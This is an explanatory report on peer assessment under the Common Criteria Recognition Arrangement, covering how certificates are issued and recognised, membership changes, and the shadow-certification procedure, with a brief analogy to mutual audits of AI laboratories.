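# Peer assessment of national certification schemes under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

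## What the arrangement recognises and who vouches for whom

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement under which government agencies from 36 countries accept each other's security certificates for information technology products. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for stating what a product should protect and checking whether it does. Typical products include firewalls, databases, smart-card chips and electronic passports. The *News and Events* page of the Common Criteria Portal, the arrangement's official website, announced Cyprus as the 36th member in August 2025.

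Each CCRA member that issues certificates does so through its own national scheme, in which laboratories test products and a certification body oversees the laboratories. No central office does either job. The other members, some of which issue no certificates, accept the results without repeating the tests, but members do examine each other's certification bodies. States that wanted to rely on one another's security audits of AI laboratories would face much the same problem, since no government could redo every foreign audit. The CCRA has used one approach to this problem for more than two decades.

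### From the developer to a foreign buyer

Germany certified Genugate 11.0, a firewall made by genua GmbH, on 23 February 2026. By August, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency had included it in a list of certified firewalls (IPA, 2026). Any certified product reaches foreign buyers in the same way.

The route begins with a Security Target, the document in which the developer states what the product protects and how. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US standards agency that helped to write the criteria, describes this document as the basis for agreement among all parties about what security the product offers. It covers the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, its security functions and how much checking the evaluators will do. A firewall's developer might claim that the device drops any traffic its rules don't permit, and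 assume that it is kept in a locked room and run by competent administrators. The evaluation would then exclude physical tampering, even if it were easy. The developer can write the claims itself or adopt a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product.

The developer then hands the Security Target, the product and its documentation to an evaluation laboratory. These laboratories are usually commercial and work under contract to a client, often the developer. The laboratory checks whether the Security Target is complete and consistent enough to test against before evaluating the product. It reports its findings to the certification body in a confidential Evaluation Technical Report.

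The certification body can observe a laboratory's evaluation in progress or review it once finished. It then decides whether the laboratory applied the criteria and methods correctly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions in the Evaluation Technical Report. It need not repeat the laboratory's tests. If satisfied, it publishes a certification report summarising the results and issues the certificate.

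A government must authorise a certificate before it counts under the arrangement. This step is easy to miss in Germany, because the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) both belongs to the arrangement and runs the certification body. In the Common Criteria Portal's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), adopted in May 2000, the signatories accepted that a non-governmental body could certify competently. But recognising a foreign certificate involves commitments that only a government can make, so they separated issuing certificates from recognising them.

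The buyer sees fairly little of the evaluation. IPA's entry for the genugate firewall gives the product, the developer, the assurance level, a country code and a date, with a link to the German certification report. A Japanese ministry can read that report and the Security Target, but it does not get the laboratory's detailed findings. Under the arrangement, Japan does not need to test the firewall again. A certificate stays on the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2024) register for five years from its date of issue, after which the portal moves it to an archive unless its validity has been extended.

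### Accreditation and licensing

A laboratory normally needs two approvals before it may evaluate anything, and they come from different places.

Accreditation comes from an outside accreditation body, which assesses other organisations against published standards. The standard is ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. The May 2000 text named their predecessors, ISO Guides 25 and 65 and the matching European norms. Its glossary, in the Common Criteria Portal copy, defines accreditation as formal confirmation of impartiality and of general technical, methodological and procedural competence. Because that competence is general, a laboratory that tests drinking water can also hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation.

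Licensing is narrower, and the certification body itself grants the licence. It judges whether a laboratory is technically competent specifically in IT security evaluation, and authorises the laboratory to work within that one scheme. A published licensing policy sets out how to apply and what training and security requirements an applicant must meet. The certification body thus decides who may test and later judges whether the testing was good enough.

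Accreditation is the usual evidence that a laboratory or certification body is run in an orderly way, but the May 2000 text of the arrangement does not require it. A country can instead establish either one by law or official procedure, provided that the laboratory or body meets requirements in the annexes.

All of these approvals come from within one country. A national accreditation body vouches for the general competence of the laboratory and often of the certification body. The certification body vouches for the laboratory's security expertise and for each evaluation, and the government vouches for the certification body. A foreign member that accepted the certificate on this basis alone would be relying on the home country's judgement of its own scheme. Peer assessment by other members is the only point at which anyone outside the home country examines how the certification body handles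 security evaluations.

### What other members recognise

Common Criteria evaluations come in seven standard packages, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), from EAL1, the lightest, to EAL7. A "+" after the level means that the developer has added requirements from outside the package. Common Criteria India, the Indian scheme, tells applicants that a higher level means evaluators have verified the claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

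Recognition does not extend to everything a scheme may certify. Under the text now in force, agreed in 2014, the Common Criteria Portal gives two ways for a product certificate to qualify:

- The certificate claims compliance with a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP), a shared set of requirements that an international technical community has written with the Management Committee's endorsement. The profile can draw on assurance requirements up to EAL4.
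- The certificate claims EAL1 or EAL2. It may add flaw remediation, the requirements on how a developer receives reports of security flaws and corrects them, which appear in certificates under the code ALC_FLR.

If a certificate claims EAL3 or higher without a cPP, other members treat it as an EAL2 certificate. They have not agreed to rely on the additional work, though nobody disputes that it took place.

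In January 2026, Italy's certification body, OCSI, certified Everfox Data Guard, a product that guards the boundary between networks, at EAL4 with flaw remediation and without a protection profile (*Certification Report*, 2026). A note on the certificate limits recognition under the CCRA to EAL2 and flaw remediation. The same limit probably applies to Genugate. Its entry on the Japanese list reads EAL4+, with flaw remediation among the additions, and gives no sign of a cPP. If there is none, Japan's recognition under the arrangement covers the firewall only as an EAL2 product whose developer has a procedure for fixing flaws.

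For firewalls, the relevant cPP is the network device profile from the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), whose members come from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities, according to the ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP* (2025). That document accompanies version 4.0 of the profile, dated 25 November 2025. A separate ND iTC module adds the requirements specific to firewalls, with evaluation activities dated 30 March 2026. Because the profile fixes what a developer has to claim and the supporting document sets out how the laboratory has to check it, both have less discretion than with a Security Target written from scratch. A new cPP qualifies for recognition only after its supporting documents have passed a review against the standard. The Common Criteria Portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting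 Documents (SD)* page lists the profiles that have reached this stage separately from those still waiting.

IPA lists Juniper's SRX firewalls, certified in Australia on 30 March 2026, as "PP Compliant". The label means that the product meets a protection profile, but it does not show whether that profile is a cPP or one that a single country wrote for itself. A buyer can check the certification report to find out.

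Cisco's firewall software shows that recognition does not end repeat evaluations. In the January edition of the Japanese list, IPA (2026) recorded several American "PP Compliant" certificates from February 2025 for version 7.4 of Cisco's Threat Defense software on different hardware. The March edition (IPA, 2026) includes a Dutch certificate at EAL4+ for the same version, issued on 23 March 2025. The list does not give Cisco's reasons, but one plausible reason is that some buyers want a higher level than the CCRA recognises. A separate European agreement, SOGIS, recognises components up to EAL4. A vendor may still have reasons to buy a second evaluation even though the arrangement removes a government's reason to demand one.

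### Classified uses and legal force

Under Article 3, a member may decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with national, international or European law. The article singles out products meant to protect classified information, or information under an equivalent official marking, and a member may decline the certificate for that use only. A defence ministry can insist on its own evaluation of a firewall even though a tax office in the same country has to accept a foreign one. The signatories expected this, and noted in the preamble that governments would probably buy products for some sensitive systems under separate agreements.

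The exception matters for any comparison with AI laboratories. States excluded from the arrangement the cases where a failure would hurt them most, so the CCRA's record is largely one of states relying on each other's certificates for ordinary commercial products.

In Article 18 the members accept that the arrangement does not bind them in national, international or European law, that it creates no rights or obligations that outsiders could invoke, and that they will not try to enforce it in any court. Accordingly, participants elsewhere "plan to" or "should" recognise certificates, and hardly ever "shall". The main sanction is to withdraw recognition, which any member can do alone. If two members disagree about a certificate and the Management Committee, on which all members sit, cannot settle the matter, each may stop recognising the certificates in question under Article 11, as long as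 it notifies the committee.

A certificate does not guarantee anything about the product. Under Article 18, neither the certificate nor its recognition abroad is an endorsement or warranty. In a February 2024 certificate, BSI (2024) disclaims any warranty by itself or by any organisation that recognises the certificate. A foreign buyer therefore has no claim on the German state if a firewall certified by BSI fails. Governments in the arrangement vouch for how the judgement behind a certificate was reached.

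### Why the members check certifiers

The arrangement grew out of a period when countries evaluated products under different criteria. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the "Orange Book" in the early 1980s. Four European countries produced a joint set of criteria in 1991, Canada published another in early 1993, and the United States drafted a replacement for its own that same year. A vendor with customers on both sides of the Atlantic could have to pay for a new evaluation, under different rules, in each market. As a stopgap, NIST in 1996 recommended low-assurance products evaluated under any of the American, Canadian or European criteria, but conceded that full equivalence was hard to establish.

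By then the seven government organisations behind the rival criteria had been merging them for three years, and the resulting Common Criteria made a formal agreement possible. Six of the seven signed it on 5 October 1998, on behalf of Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agreement was 44 pages long, according to Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998). Troy, NIST's contact for the project, explained in *Common Criteria News* that the seventh organisation, from the Netherlands, did not sign because the Dutch evaluation programme was not yet in place. Australia and New Zealand joined next, bringing the total to seven countries, according to NSA's *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement*.

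A new text, backed by thirteen countries, took effect on 23 May 2000. It covered certificates up to EAL4 and dropped the word "mutual" from the title, which made sense because a country could now accept certificates without issuing any. The members ratified the present text on 8 September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, this text lowered the general limit to EAL2 but kept the EAL4 limit until 8 September 2017 for certifications already under way and updates to older certificates.

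The arrangement's purpose has stayed the same throughout. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *About The Common Criteria* page, certified products should be usable "without the need for further evaluation". This aim rules out the most obvious safeguard, which is for each government to re-examine every foreign evaluation in depth. Doing so would catch individual mistakes, but it would also repeat much of the work that the arrangement was supposed to save.

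The signatories did not think a common standard was sufficient by itself. They wrote in the preamble of the May 2000 text that even the most carefully written criteria "cannot cover every eventuality", and that expert judgement is necessary both in applying them and in overseeing their application. For example, an evaluator trying to break into a firewall has to decide when to stop, and whether an attack that nearly worked is within the reach of the attacker assumed in the Security Target. Two competent evaluators using the same standard can disagree about either decision. Accreditation does not settle such disagreements, because an accreditation body mostly establishes that an organisation is impartial and has sound procedures.

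The arrangement assesses the people who exercise judgement in certification. A certification body licenses the laboratories in its scheme and reviews their evaluations, so confidence in that body can stand in for confidence in every certificate it issues. Assessing the body takes little work compared with checking individual products, and it directs scrutiny at human judgement, where the standard is weakest. It also assumes, although the preamble does not say so, that a body which judges well when foreign assessors are present will judge about as well on the products they never look at.

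## Members that issue certificates and members that only accept them

Half of the CCRA's members issue no certificates under the arrangement and have no certification body for the others to assess. The members that do issue certificates supply the assessors.

The arrangement has distinguished between authorising and consuming members since its May 2000 text. Under Article 1, in the Common Criteria Portal copy, every member is a government organisation or agency that represents its country, so a private certifier or a laboratory can't join. A consuming member must have an interest in using certified products but doesn't need the means to evaluate them. An authorising member sponsors a certification body in its own country and authorises that body's certificates.

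Article 1 also uses the term "Qualified Participants" for authorising members whose own organisations have the resources and expertise of a compliant certification body (one that the other members have accepted). The distinction makes sense because the arrangement also allows non-governmental certifiers. A government could in principle authorise certificates from a private body while employing hardly any experts itself, and it would then have nobody to send when another country's scheme needed assessing. In practice, almost all authorising members seem to be Qualified Participants. The Common Criteria Portal's page about the arrangement refers any scheme that has applied "to become a Qualified Participant" to the procedure for new certification bodies, as if every successful applicant became a Qualified Participant.

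### What each side gains and owes

A consuming member's main obligation is to recognise certificates. When Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority described the commitment as recognising Common Criteria certificates for IT products and protection profiles. The exceptions for classified uses and conflicting laws apply to all members. Under Article 13, each member pays its own costs. For a consuming member, these are probably little more than staff time and travel to meetings, since it has no laboratories to license and no evaluations to review.

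The benefits for a consuming member are less obvious. Certification reports are public, and the arrangement doesn't stop a government outside it from buying a certified firewall and reading the German report on it. Membership adds a seat on the Management Committee, and so a say in whose certificates are recognized. Members also plan to share information relevant to the arrangement, as far as their national laws allow. A country that hopes to issue certificates must first join as a consumer.

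Much of the gain from being an authorising member goes to the country's industry. A local developer can have a product evaluated at home and use the certificate to sell it abroad. In Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria*, a regional manager at the IT company T-Systems said that Singapore's acceptance as an authorising member would cement its position as an international hub. Members that run a scheme can also have influence over the standard. India, an authorising member since September 2013, took the chair of the Common Criteria Development Board for two years from April 2026, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). The board manages technical work on the criteria and the evaluation method.

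Members that issue certificates also have much heavier obligations than members that only accept them. The certification body has to monitor every evaluation under way in its scheme "at an appropriate level". It must also make sure that its laboratories work impartially, apply the criteria consistently and protect confidential information. The member should publish brief details of products certified in other countries, including those that compete with its own vendors' products. It accepts an assessment of its certification body at least every five years, and it is expected to help assess other members' certification bodies. The CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) requires at least two qualified experts for each assessment of a new scheme.

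### The current membership

The member list of the CCRA showed 18 authorising and 18 consuming members on 24 September 2026, the same numbers as after Cyprus joined.

- **Authorising:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States.
- **Consuming:** Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

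In May 2026, Onmanorama also gave 18 authorising and 18 consuming members, but Lokmat Times' *India to chair Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) from 2026 to 2028* gave 20 authorising members, two more than the official list shows. The total may have risen since September, as the programme for the arrangement's annual conference in Rome included a slot on 29 September for new countries to sign, listed in ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*. Any that signed would start as consuming members.

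Different kinds of agencies run the authorising schemes. The American scheme belongs to the Department of Defense and has a Fort Meade address, and the Spanish certification body sits within the national intelligence service. Turkey's certification body is part of a standards institution, and Poland's is a research institute. Assessors may therefore have to judge colleagues from a very different kind of organisation from their own.

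Seven of the 18 authorising members belong to the European Union. EU national schemes may have issued no new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC*, an account by the commercial certifier atsec of the EU scheme that replaced them. All seven members are still listed as authorising.

### From consuming to authorising

A country must spend at least two years as a consuming member before it can apply to become an authorising one. The Management Committee adopted this rule in September 2006, in the CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant*. The Executive Subcommittee, which coordinates assessments, had proposed it, believing that applicants needed time to gain experience of setting up and operating a compliant scheme and of how the arrangement works.

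By attending meetings for two years, a member can plausibly learn how the others settle questions of interpretation and what they expect from one another. But accepting foreign certificates teaches a government very little about overseeing a laboratory. It learns that only if it builds a scheme at home during those two years, which the rule doesn't require. The rule is best understood as a waiting period. The actual test is shadow certification, in which foreign experts examine how the applicant oversees its laboratories.

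The two recent cases with known dates both took longer than the minimum. Poland joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and became an authorising one in February 2023, a little over four years later. Computer Weekly reported that Singapore had been a consuming member since 2005, but its Cyber Security Agency only began working towards the higher status in mid-2016. The other members accepted its scheme in January 2019. The two and a half years of active work probably reflect the effort involved better than the fourteen years of membership, though one case is weak evidence.

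Ukraine also wants to move from accepting certificates to issuing them. Its specialists attended the CCRA meetings in Tokyo in April 2026, their second time at such meetings since the country joined. ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute that sent them, said that taking part in the governing bodies is one of the conditions for moving up from consumer status. It expects the change to win foreign recognition for Ukrainian certificates and help the country's IT products enter foreign markets. Based on its accession date, Ukraine could apply from about June 2027.

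### Who votes on whom

Each country has one vote on the Management Committee, including the United States, even though two of its agencies, NIST and NSA, signed the May 2000 text. A simple majority decides by default. With 18 members in each group, neither group can win an ordinary vote by itself if everyone takes part.

Admission is stricter, because Article 9 requires the existing members to consent unanimously to a new member, and to any certification body that wants the others to accept it as compliant. Members must also agree unanimously to any change to the arrangement's text. Ethiopia, a consuming member since 2017, could therefore have blocked the approval of Poland's scheme in 2023, just as Germany could.

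Consuming members, which accept certificates but don't issue them, vote on schemes that they could not run themselves. The case for letting them vote is that they are affected by the result. Once the committee accepts a scheme, a ministry in Addis Ababa is supposed to rely on its certificates, and it is less able than a German ministry to notice if they are poor. But a government without its own evaluators can't easily tell whether a foreign certification body has judged a laboratory's work well, so it has to rely on the assessors' report and the Executive Subcommittee's view of that report. Its vote therefore mostly expresses confidence in the assessors and is a poor safeguard against a mistake they have missed.

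Unanimity also gives every member a veto that it could use for reasons unrelated to IT security. Qatar's acceptance in March 2023 is mildly reassuring, because it needed the consent of Israel, with which Qatar has no diplomatic relations. But members may still have used the veto this way in other cases, since a failed application might never become public.

Leaving is far easier than joining. Under Article 16, a member can end its participation, or give up the compliant status of its certification body, by notifying the other members in writing, without needing their agreement.

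### Changes since 2019

The Common Criteria Portal announced the following changes between January 2019 and August 2025. The last two columns give the number of members in each category after each change.

| Date | Change | Authorising | Consuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Singapore becomes authorising | 18 | 11 |
| January 2019 | Indonesia joins | 18 | 12 |
| September 2019 | Slovakia joins | 18 | 13 |
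| October 2019 | United Kingdom becomes consuming | 17 | 14 |
| October 2021 | New Zealand becomes consuming | 16 | 15 |
| February 2023 | Poland becomes authorising | 17 | 14 |
| March 2023 | Qatar becomes authorising | 18 | 13 |
| December 2024 | Jordan and Belgium join | 18 | 15 |
| June 2025 | Ukraine joins | 18 | 16 |
| July 2025 | Bangladesh joins | 18 | 17 |
| August 2025 | Cyprus joins | 18 | 18 |

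The UK stopped issuing certificates, although it had signed the original agreement in 1998. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that good security depends on several things, including how developers build a product, how it fits into a wider system and how quickly people respond to threats. NCSC thought that evaluating individual products still contributed to security, but less than before, and few British developers or buyers were asking for certificates. It concluded that a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. The UK continues to recognise other members' certificates, and it promised to keep contributing to shared protection profiles for technologies that interest it.

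NCSC still has products tested. Its current approach is Cyber Resilience Testing, according to Becrypt (2026), a British vendor whose operating system has been through the process. NCSC-endorsed laboratories examine what the product does and how the vendor governs its development and maintenance. Becrypt has an interest in praising a test that it passed, but its description fits the reasons that NCSC gave in 2019. The UK seems to have kept much of its ability to judge products while giving up the arrangement under which other countries would accept the results.

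New Zealand and Australia ran a joint certification body, the Australasian Certification Authority, for many years. New Zealand then gave up authorising status to reflect its actual level of effort in the joint programme and in the CCRA, and Australia carried on alone under a slightly different name. The change took effect in October 2021, but the portal only announced it in November 2022. In between, anyone relying on the portal's news page would have been wrong about who ran the Australasian scheme.

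Both countries decided that issuing certificates wasn't worth the effort, and neither gave a failed assessment as its reason. Any arrangement that depends on volunteers runs this risk. A member that stops issuing certificates but still recognises them keeps most of the benefit for its government buyers and avoids nearly all of the work. Its vendors lose a home scheme, but if few of them want one, as in the UK, the member has little reason to keep issuing certificates.

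### Fewer assessors per member

Since Singapore's promotion in January 2019, the number of consuming members has risen from 11 to 18, while the number of authorising members has returned to its starting level. The number of certification bodies that could provide experts for peer assessments has still risen from 17 to 18, because Australia and New Zealand were counted separately in 2019 although they shared one body.

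Admitting another consuming member like Cyprus adds almost no work for those 18 bodies, because a country without a scheme has nothing to assess. But the new members don't share the work either, and more governments now depend on roughly the same number of certification bodies to check one another.

Peer assessment would come under strain if several of the newcomers tried to qualify to issue certificates at about the same time. Jordan and Belgium will complete two years as members in December 2026, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus will do so in mid-2027. Of the five, Ukraine has publicly stated its ambition to issue certificates. Jordan's entry on the member list already names a "Jordan Common Criteria Scheme", but this is weak evidence of a plan, because the British entry still names a scheme that closed in 2019. Each applicant would need a team of foreign experts to assess it before it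 could provide any experts of its own, and its scheme would then need repeat assessments.

Members' experience matters as well as their number. Poland and Qatar have made up for the loss of the UK and New Zealand in number, but a certification body accepted in 2023 has had much less time to build a staff of experienced certifiers than one that had been operating since the 1990s. Article 12 helps somewhat by letting a member use contractors in assessments if they have appropriate expertise and the member notifies the others, but the member still needs someone who knows enough to choose the contractors and judge their reports.

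## Shadow certification of a new scheme

Before other countries rely on a new scheme's certificates, a team of foreign certifiers assesses the scheme through shadow certification. Version 2.5 of the CCRA procedure, revised on 12 November 2020, still appears to be current.

The visiting team follows the applicant's certification body through a real evaluation, from the laboratory's work plan to the certifier's comments, and judges how well the body oversaw the laboratory. The team applies the applicant's own principles of certification, so a scheme can organise its work quite differently from the German or Canadian one and still pass, as long as it meets the requirements in three annexes to the arrangement. Annex B covers the scheme and its laboratories, Annex C the certification body, and Annex G what an applicant has to provide.

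### The application

A country can apply in writing to the chair of the Management Committee after at least two years as a consuming member. The chair acknowledges the application within two weeks and passes it to the Executive Subcommittee, which considers it at its next meeting. The applicant gets an answer within two weeks of that meeting and, if the subcommittee agrees to go ahead, a date.

The applicant promises to pay all the team's costs, whether or not it passes. Otherwise, members cover their own costs under Article 13. If only successful applicants paid, the assessors' home agencies would lose money by failing one, so the rule removes a small incentive to be lenient. The sum is probably small compared with the cost of hiring certifiers and attracting laboratories.

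The applicant's documents about its scheme must be in English, and both sides speak English during the visit unless they agree on another language. English is strongly recommended, but not required, for the rest of the evaluation evidence. An assessor who can't read Polish or Arabic might therefore have to rely on the host to explain a test record.

The file describes the whole scheme, including the certification body's legal basis, its quality manual, its procedures, its licensing policy and its rules for protecting commercial secrets. It lists each laboratory as commercial or governmental and contains templates for certificates and certification reports.

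The applicant also explains how its country's laws affect evaluations, certificates and recognition, and declares that no law in force or about to take effect would give it, or the products it certifies, an unfair advantage under the arrangement. The team's checklist has no item for testing that declaration, and a certifier from another country is not well placed to test it.

### One evaluation or two

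The applicant nominates at least two evaluations that fall within the arrangement's scope. For each, it describes the product, the state of the work and the cPP or EAL that the developer claims. The laboratory must have received and analysed most of the evidence, though it need not have finished, and the records must show that certifiers have also done substantial work. If the developer doesn't claim a cPP, the product's security requirements should be broad enough for a meaningful assessment, because a very simple product would give a certifier few occasions to question the laboratory's work.

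The procedure is inconsistent about how many of these evaluations the team then reviews. The overview requires at least two. The detailed instructions have the team select one, and elsewhere they refer to "at least one". They also give the choice to the shadow team in one passage and to the Executive Subcommittee in another. The most likely explanation is that the members revised parts of an older text without changing the rest to match.

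A team could satisfy most of the wording by studying one evaluation closely and using the other to fill gaps. The instructions allow for this because a single evaluation may not show every certification activity or the work of a representative sample of certifiers. Having two evaluations matters most in a scheme with several certifiers, since one file mainly shows how well the people assigned to it did their job. Two files from different certifiers would give some idea of whether the scheme holds them to the same standard. Either way, the team chooses from a list that the applicant drew up, and the applicant has good reason to leave out its weakest work.

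The applicant may offer two further evaluations that it completed in the previous twelve months. If the team has time to review them and finds them compliant, the scheme can issue recognised certificates for those products. A vendor that chose an unproven scheme need not then pay for a second evaluation elsewhere, which probably helps a new scheme find its first customers.

### Who can be an assessor

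The Executive Subcommittee puts together a team of at least two experts, and the Management Committee approves it. Each expert must have worked as a certifier for at least two years and know how laboratories gain accreditation in the expert's own country. The CCRA strongly recommends that they have taken part in an earlier assessment, as a team member or an observer. One of them leads the team, drafts the agenda, delivers the report and monitors any corrections.

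Other members can send observers, who read the same documents and attend the same meetings but don't lead any of the work or write the report. If there are more than four team members and observers in total, the applicant has to confirm that it can accommodate them. The team leader can promote an observer to full team member during the visit if the observer has the required experience and the applicant doesn't object. For a certification body that has never supplied an assessor, observing is the obvious way to train one. It is also one of the few ways the arrangement can enlarge its small pool of assessors.

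The entry requirement for assessors is modest. It is based on years of experience rather than number of certifications, so a certifier from a scheme that handles few products can qualify after overseeing only a handful of evaluations. An assessor also does not need experience with the type of product under review. Someone who has spent two years on firewalls could judge how a foreign colleague handled a smart-card chip, where the attacks are very different. The procedure relies on the Executive Subcommittee to avoid such a mismatch.

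### Preparation and the checklist

The team starts work about four weeks before the visit. It reads the scheme's written policies and procedures, dividing them among its members if there are many. If a document is too sensitive to share, the applicant has to supply the necessary information in another form, such as a redacted copy.

Much of this reading concerns how the certification body manages its staff and records. The team looks at how the body trains certifiers, assigns them to projects, reviews their performance and handles conflicts of interest, and at what part certifiers play in assessing laboratories. The team also looks at technical consistency, meaning how the scheme stops two laboratories, or two certifiers, from settling the same question differently. This includes how the body records technical decisions and communicates them so that certifiers can follow them in later cases.

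The team then works through a checklist of 28 items, five drawn from Annex B and 23 from Annex C. For each one it enters "yes", "no" or "inconclusive" and notes the evidence. These are typical items:

- **Impartiality (C.2).** The certification body has permanent staff who answer to a senior executive and can do their daily work without influence from anyone with a commercial or financial interest in the result.
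- **Records (C.6).** The files are complete enough for an outsider to trace the course of each certification, and the body keeps them for at least five years.
- **Licensing of laboratories (B.3).** The licensing policy lets the certification body determine whether evaluators are competent in IT security and in the Common Criteria. A mere reference to ISO/IEC 17025 isn't enough.
- **Confidentiality (C.10).** The certification body doesn't disclose protected information without authority. The team checks the procedures and asks to see every complaint against the body.
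- **Withdrawal (C.15).** The body has a documented procedure for withdrawing a certificate and announces withdrawals in its public list of products.

A certification body already accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 can use the accreditation results as evidence for the Annex C items. This saves time, but part of the foreign assessment can then rest on a domestic accreditation body's judgement.

Most of the 28 items check whether something exists, such as an organisation chart, a quality manual or a procedure for disputes. Only one directly covers the competence of the certification staff, and the note beside it refers the team to the later review of real certifications for part of the evidence. A well-organised body with poor certifiers could probably pass nearly all the rest. It could also rehearse, because the checklist is public. India's certification body, part of a government directorate called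 STQC, does something similar in its own audits, using a form, *Internal Audit Report* (2024), with an annex for checking the scheme against the CCRA's requirements. Rehearsing can help if it leads a scheme to write missing procedures, but it makes a clean checklist weak evidence of how the scheme works from day to day.

### Two weeks with the records

The visit is meant to supply that evidence. The team sets aside two full weeks but can leave early if it finishes. It interviews the certifiers who handled the evaluation and can observe all oversight work during the visit, including meetings between certifiers and the laboratory's evaluators. It has access to every evaluation document the certification body used but does not independently review the laboratory's work.

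Each type of document helps the team to judge a different part of the certifier's work.

| Document | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Work plan, in which the laboratory describes the scope of the evaluation and its methods | The certifier made sure that the scope was clear, coherent and in line with the Common Criteria |
| Security Target | The developer defined the product and its claims clearly |
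| Evaluation Technical Reports | The laboratory supplied enough evidence that the product met the claimed assurance requirements |
| Observation reports, in which the laboratory raises problems | The certification body made sure that each problem had an adequate resolution |
| Certifier's review comments | The certifier oversaw the laboratory effectively and noticed weaknesses in its evidence |
| Minutes of evaluation meetings | The participants resolved technical issues satisfactorily |
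| Certification body's internal technical records | The body dealt with every issue that affected assurance |

Not every scheme will have all of these. For instance, the evaluation method doesn't define a work plan, so the content of work plans varies between countries. If the laboratory has recorded how much effort the evaluation took, the team can compare that with the plan. If an evaluation is still in progress and some papers don't exist yet, the team asks for the equivalent papers from another evaluation.

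The documents are most useful when read together. Suppose a laboratory finds that a firewall lets all traffic through for a few seconds after a restart, and writes an observation report. The developer replies that administrators only restart the firewall during maintenance, and the laboratory accepts this. But according to the Security Target, the firewall drops any traffic its rules don't permit, with no exception for restarts. A competent certifier should have challenged the reply. The team can look for that challenge in the review comments, the discussion in the minutes and the decision in the internal records. The final technical report should then describe either a corrected product or a narrower claim. If the certifier let the matter pass, the team has found a failure of judgement that it could not have found by reading the quality manual.

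This review is the most valuable part of the assessment, because it tests certifiers on decisions they made in a real case. The team also discusses any contentious issue in the evaluation with the scheme, including how the scheme handled it. The weakness is the small sample, since a certifier who handled one firewall well may do worse with a less familiar product or a less cooperative developer.

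### The verdict and the vote

Before leaving, the team tries to agree with the applicant on a list of non-conformities, the facts behind each one and how to resolve them. It records any remaining disagreement in its report, which it writes in the last days of the visit and goes through with the applicant before leaving. If the assessors disagree among themselves, the report should set out a majority and a minority opinion, which requires at least three assessors.

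The report gives one of three verdicts:

- **Compliant:** the scheme meets all the arrangement's requirements.
- **Conditionally compliant:** the scheme must take corrective action on the non-conformities that the team found.
- **Non-compliant:** the scheme has not met the requirements and has not shown that it is sufficiently capable of certifying Common Criteria evaluations.

The procedure gives no number of non-conformities that would turn a conditional pass into a failure. The choice between them depends on the applicant's capability. A competent body can write a missing procedure for withdrawing certificates in a week, but certifiers who can't recognise a weak test report need years of experience. If the applicant corrects a problem during the visit, the team still records it and considers it in the verdict.

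The team leader has one month after the visit to deliver the report to the chair of the Executive Subcommittee. The subcommittee reviews it for consistency and checks that the conclusion is sound. An applicant with non-conformities has 30 days to propose corrections and six months to make them, while the team leader monitors progress. The team then adds the corrections to its report, and the Management Committee votes in a 75-day ballot.

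An applicant with outstanding problems doesn't reach the ballot, so members normally vote on a report in which every recorded problem has an answer. Admission still requires unanimous consent, but the procedure has no rule for a member that fails to vote, which seems likely to happen eventually with 36 members. The procedure also sets no waiting period before an applicant found non-compliant can try again.

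### How long admission should take

The time limits add up to about five months for an applicant without non-conformities and about a year for one that needs all the time allowed for corrections. The times in the table run from the start of preparation, with a month taken as 30 days and six months as 183.

| Step | Time allowed | Day reached, no corrections | Day reached, full corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
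| Preparation | about 4 weeks | 28 | 28 |
| Visit | up to 2 weeks | 42 | 42 |
| Report | 1 month | 72 | 72 |
| Proposal for corrections | 30 days | – | 102 |
| Corrections | 6 months | – | 285 |
| Ballot | 75 days | 147 | 360 |

The longer total would fall to 330 days if the 30 days for proposals counted towards the six months. The overview of the procedure suggests that they do, since it gives the applicant six months to address the findings, starting from the day it learns of them.

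Waiting for meetings adds to these totals. The Executive Subcommittee takes up an application at its next meeting and puts the team's report on the agenda of a later one. For 2020, the Common Criteria Portal announced subcommittee meetings in April, which the pandemic prevented, and in November. If two meetings a year is normal, an application that just misses one could wait about six months. An applicant that just misses meetings and has a long list of corrections to make might need most of two years.

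### India and Malaysia assess Qatar

Qatar is the only recent case in which the assessors are publicly known. The portal announced it as a consuming member in June 2016, although Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency, which runs the scheme, gives the year as 2015. For several years there was little public sign of a scheme. Then, on 16 May 2022, Siddiqui (2022), in *Qatar*, a report for the Asian Telegraph, wrote that the agency had accredited three laboratories. They included TÜV Informationstechnik from Germany and Beam Teknoloji from Turkey. ("Accredited" here probably means what the CCRA calls licensing, since the approval came from the agency that runs the scheme.)

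Germany and Turkey have long-standing schemes, so Qatar could start with companies from countries experienced in Common Criteria work. It still needed its own certifiers who could judge whether those companies had done the work properly, and shadow certification is meant to test that ability.

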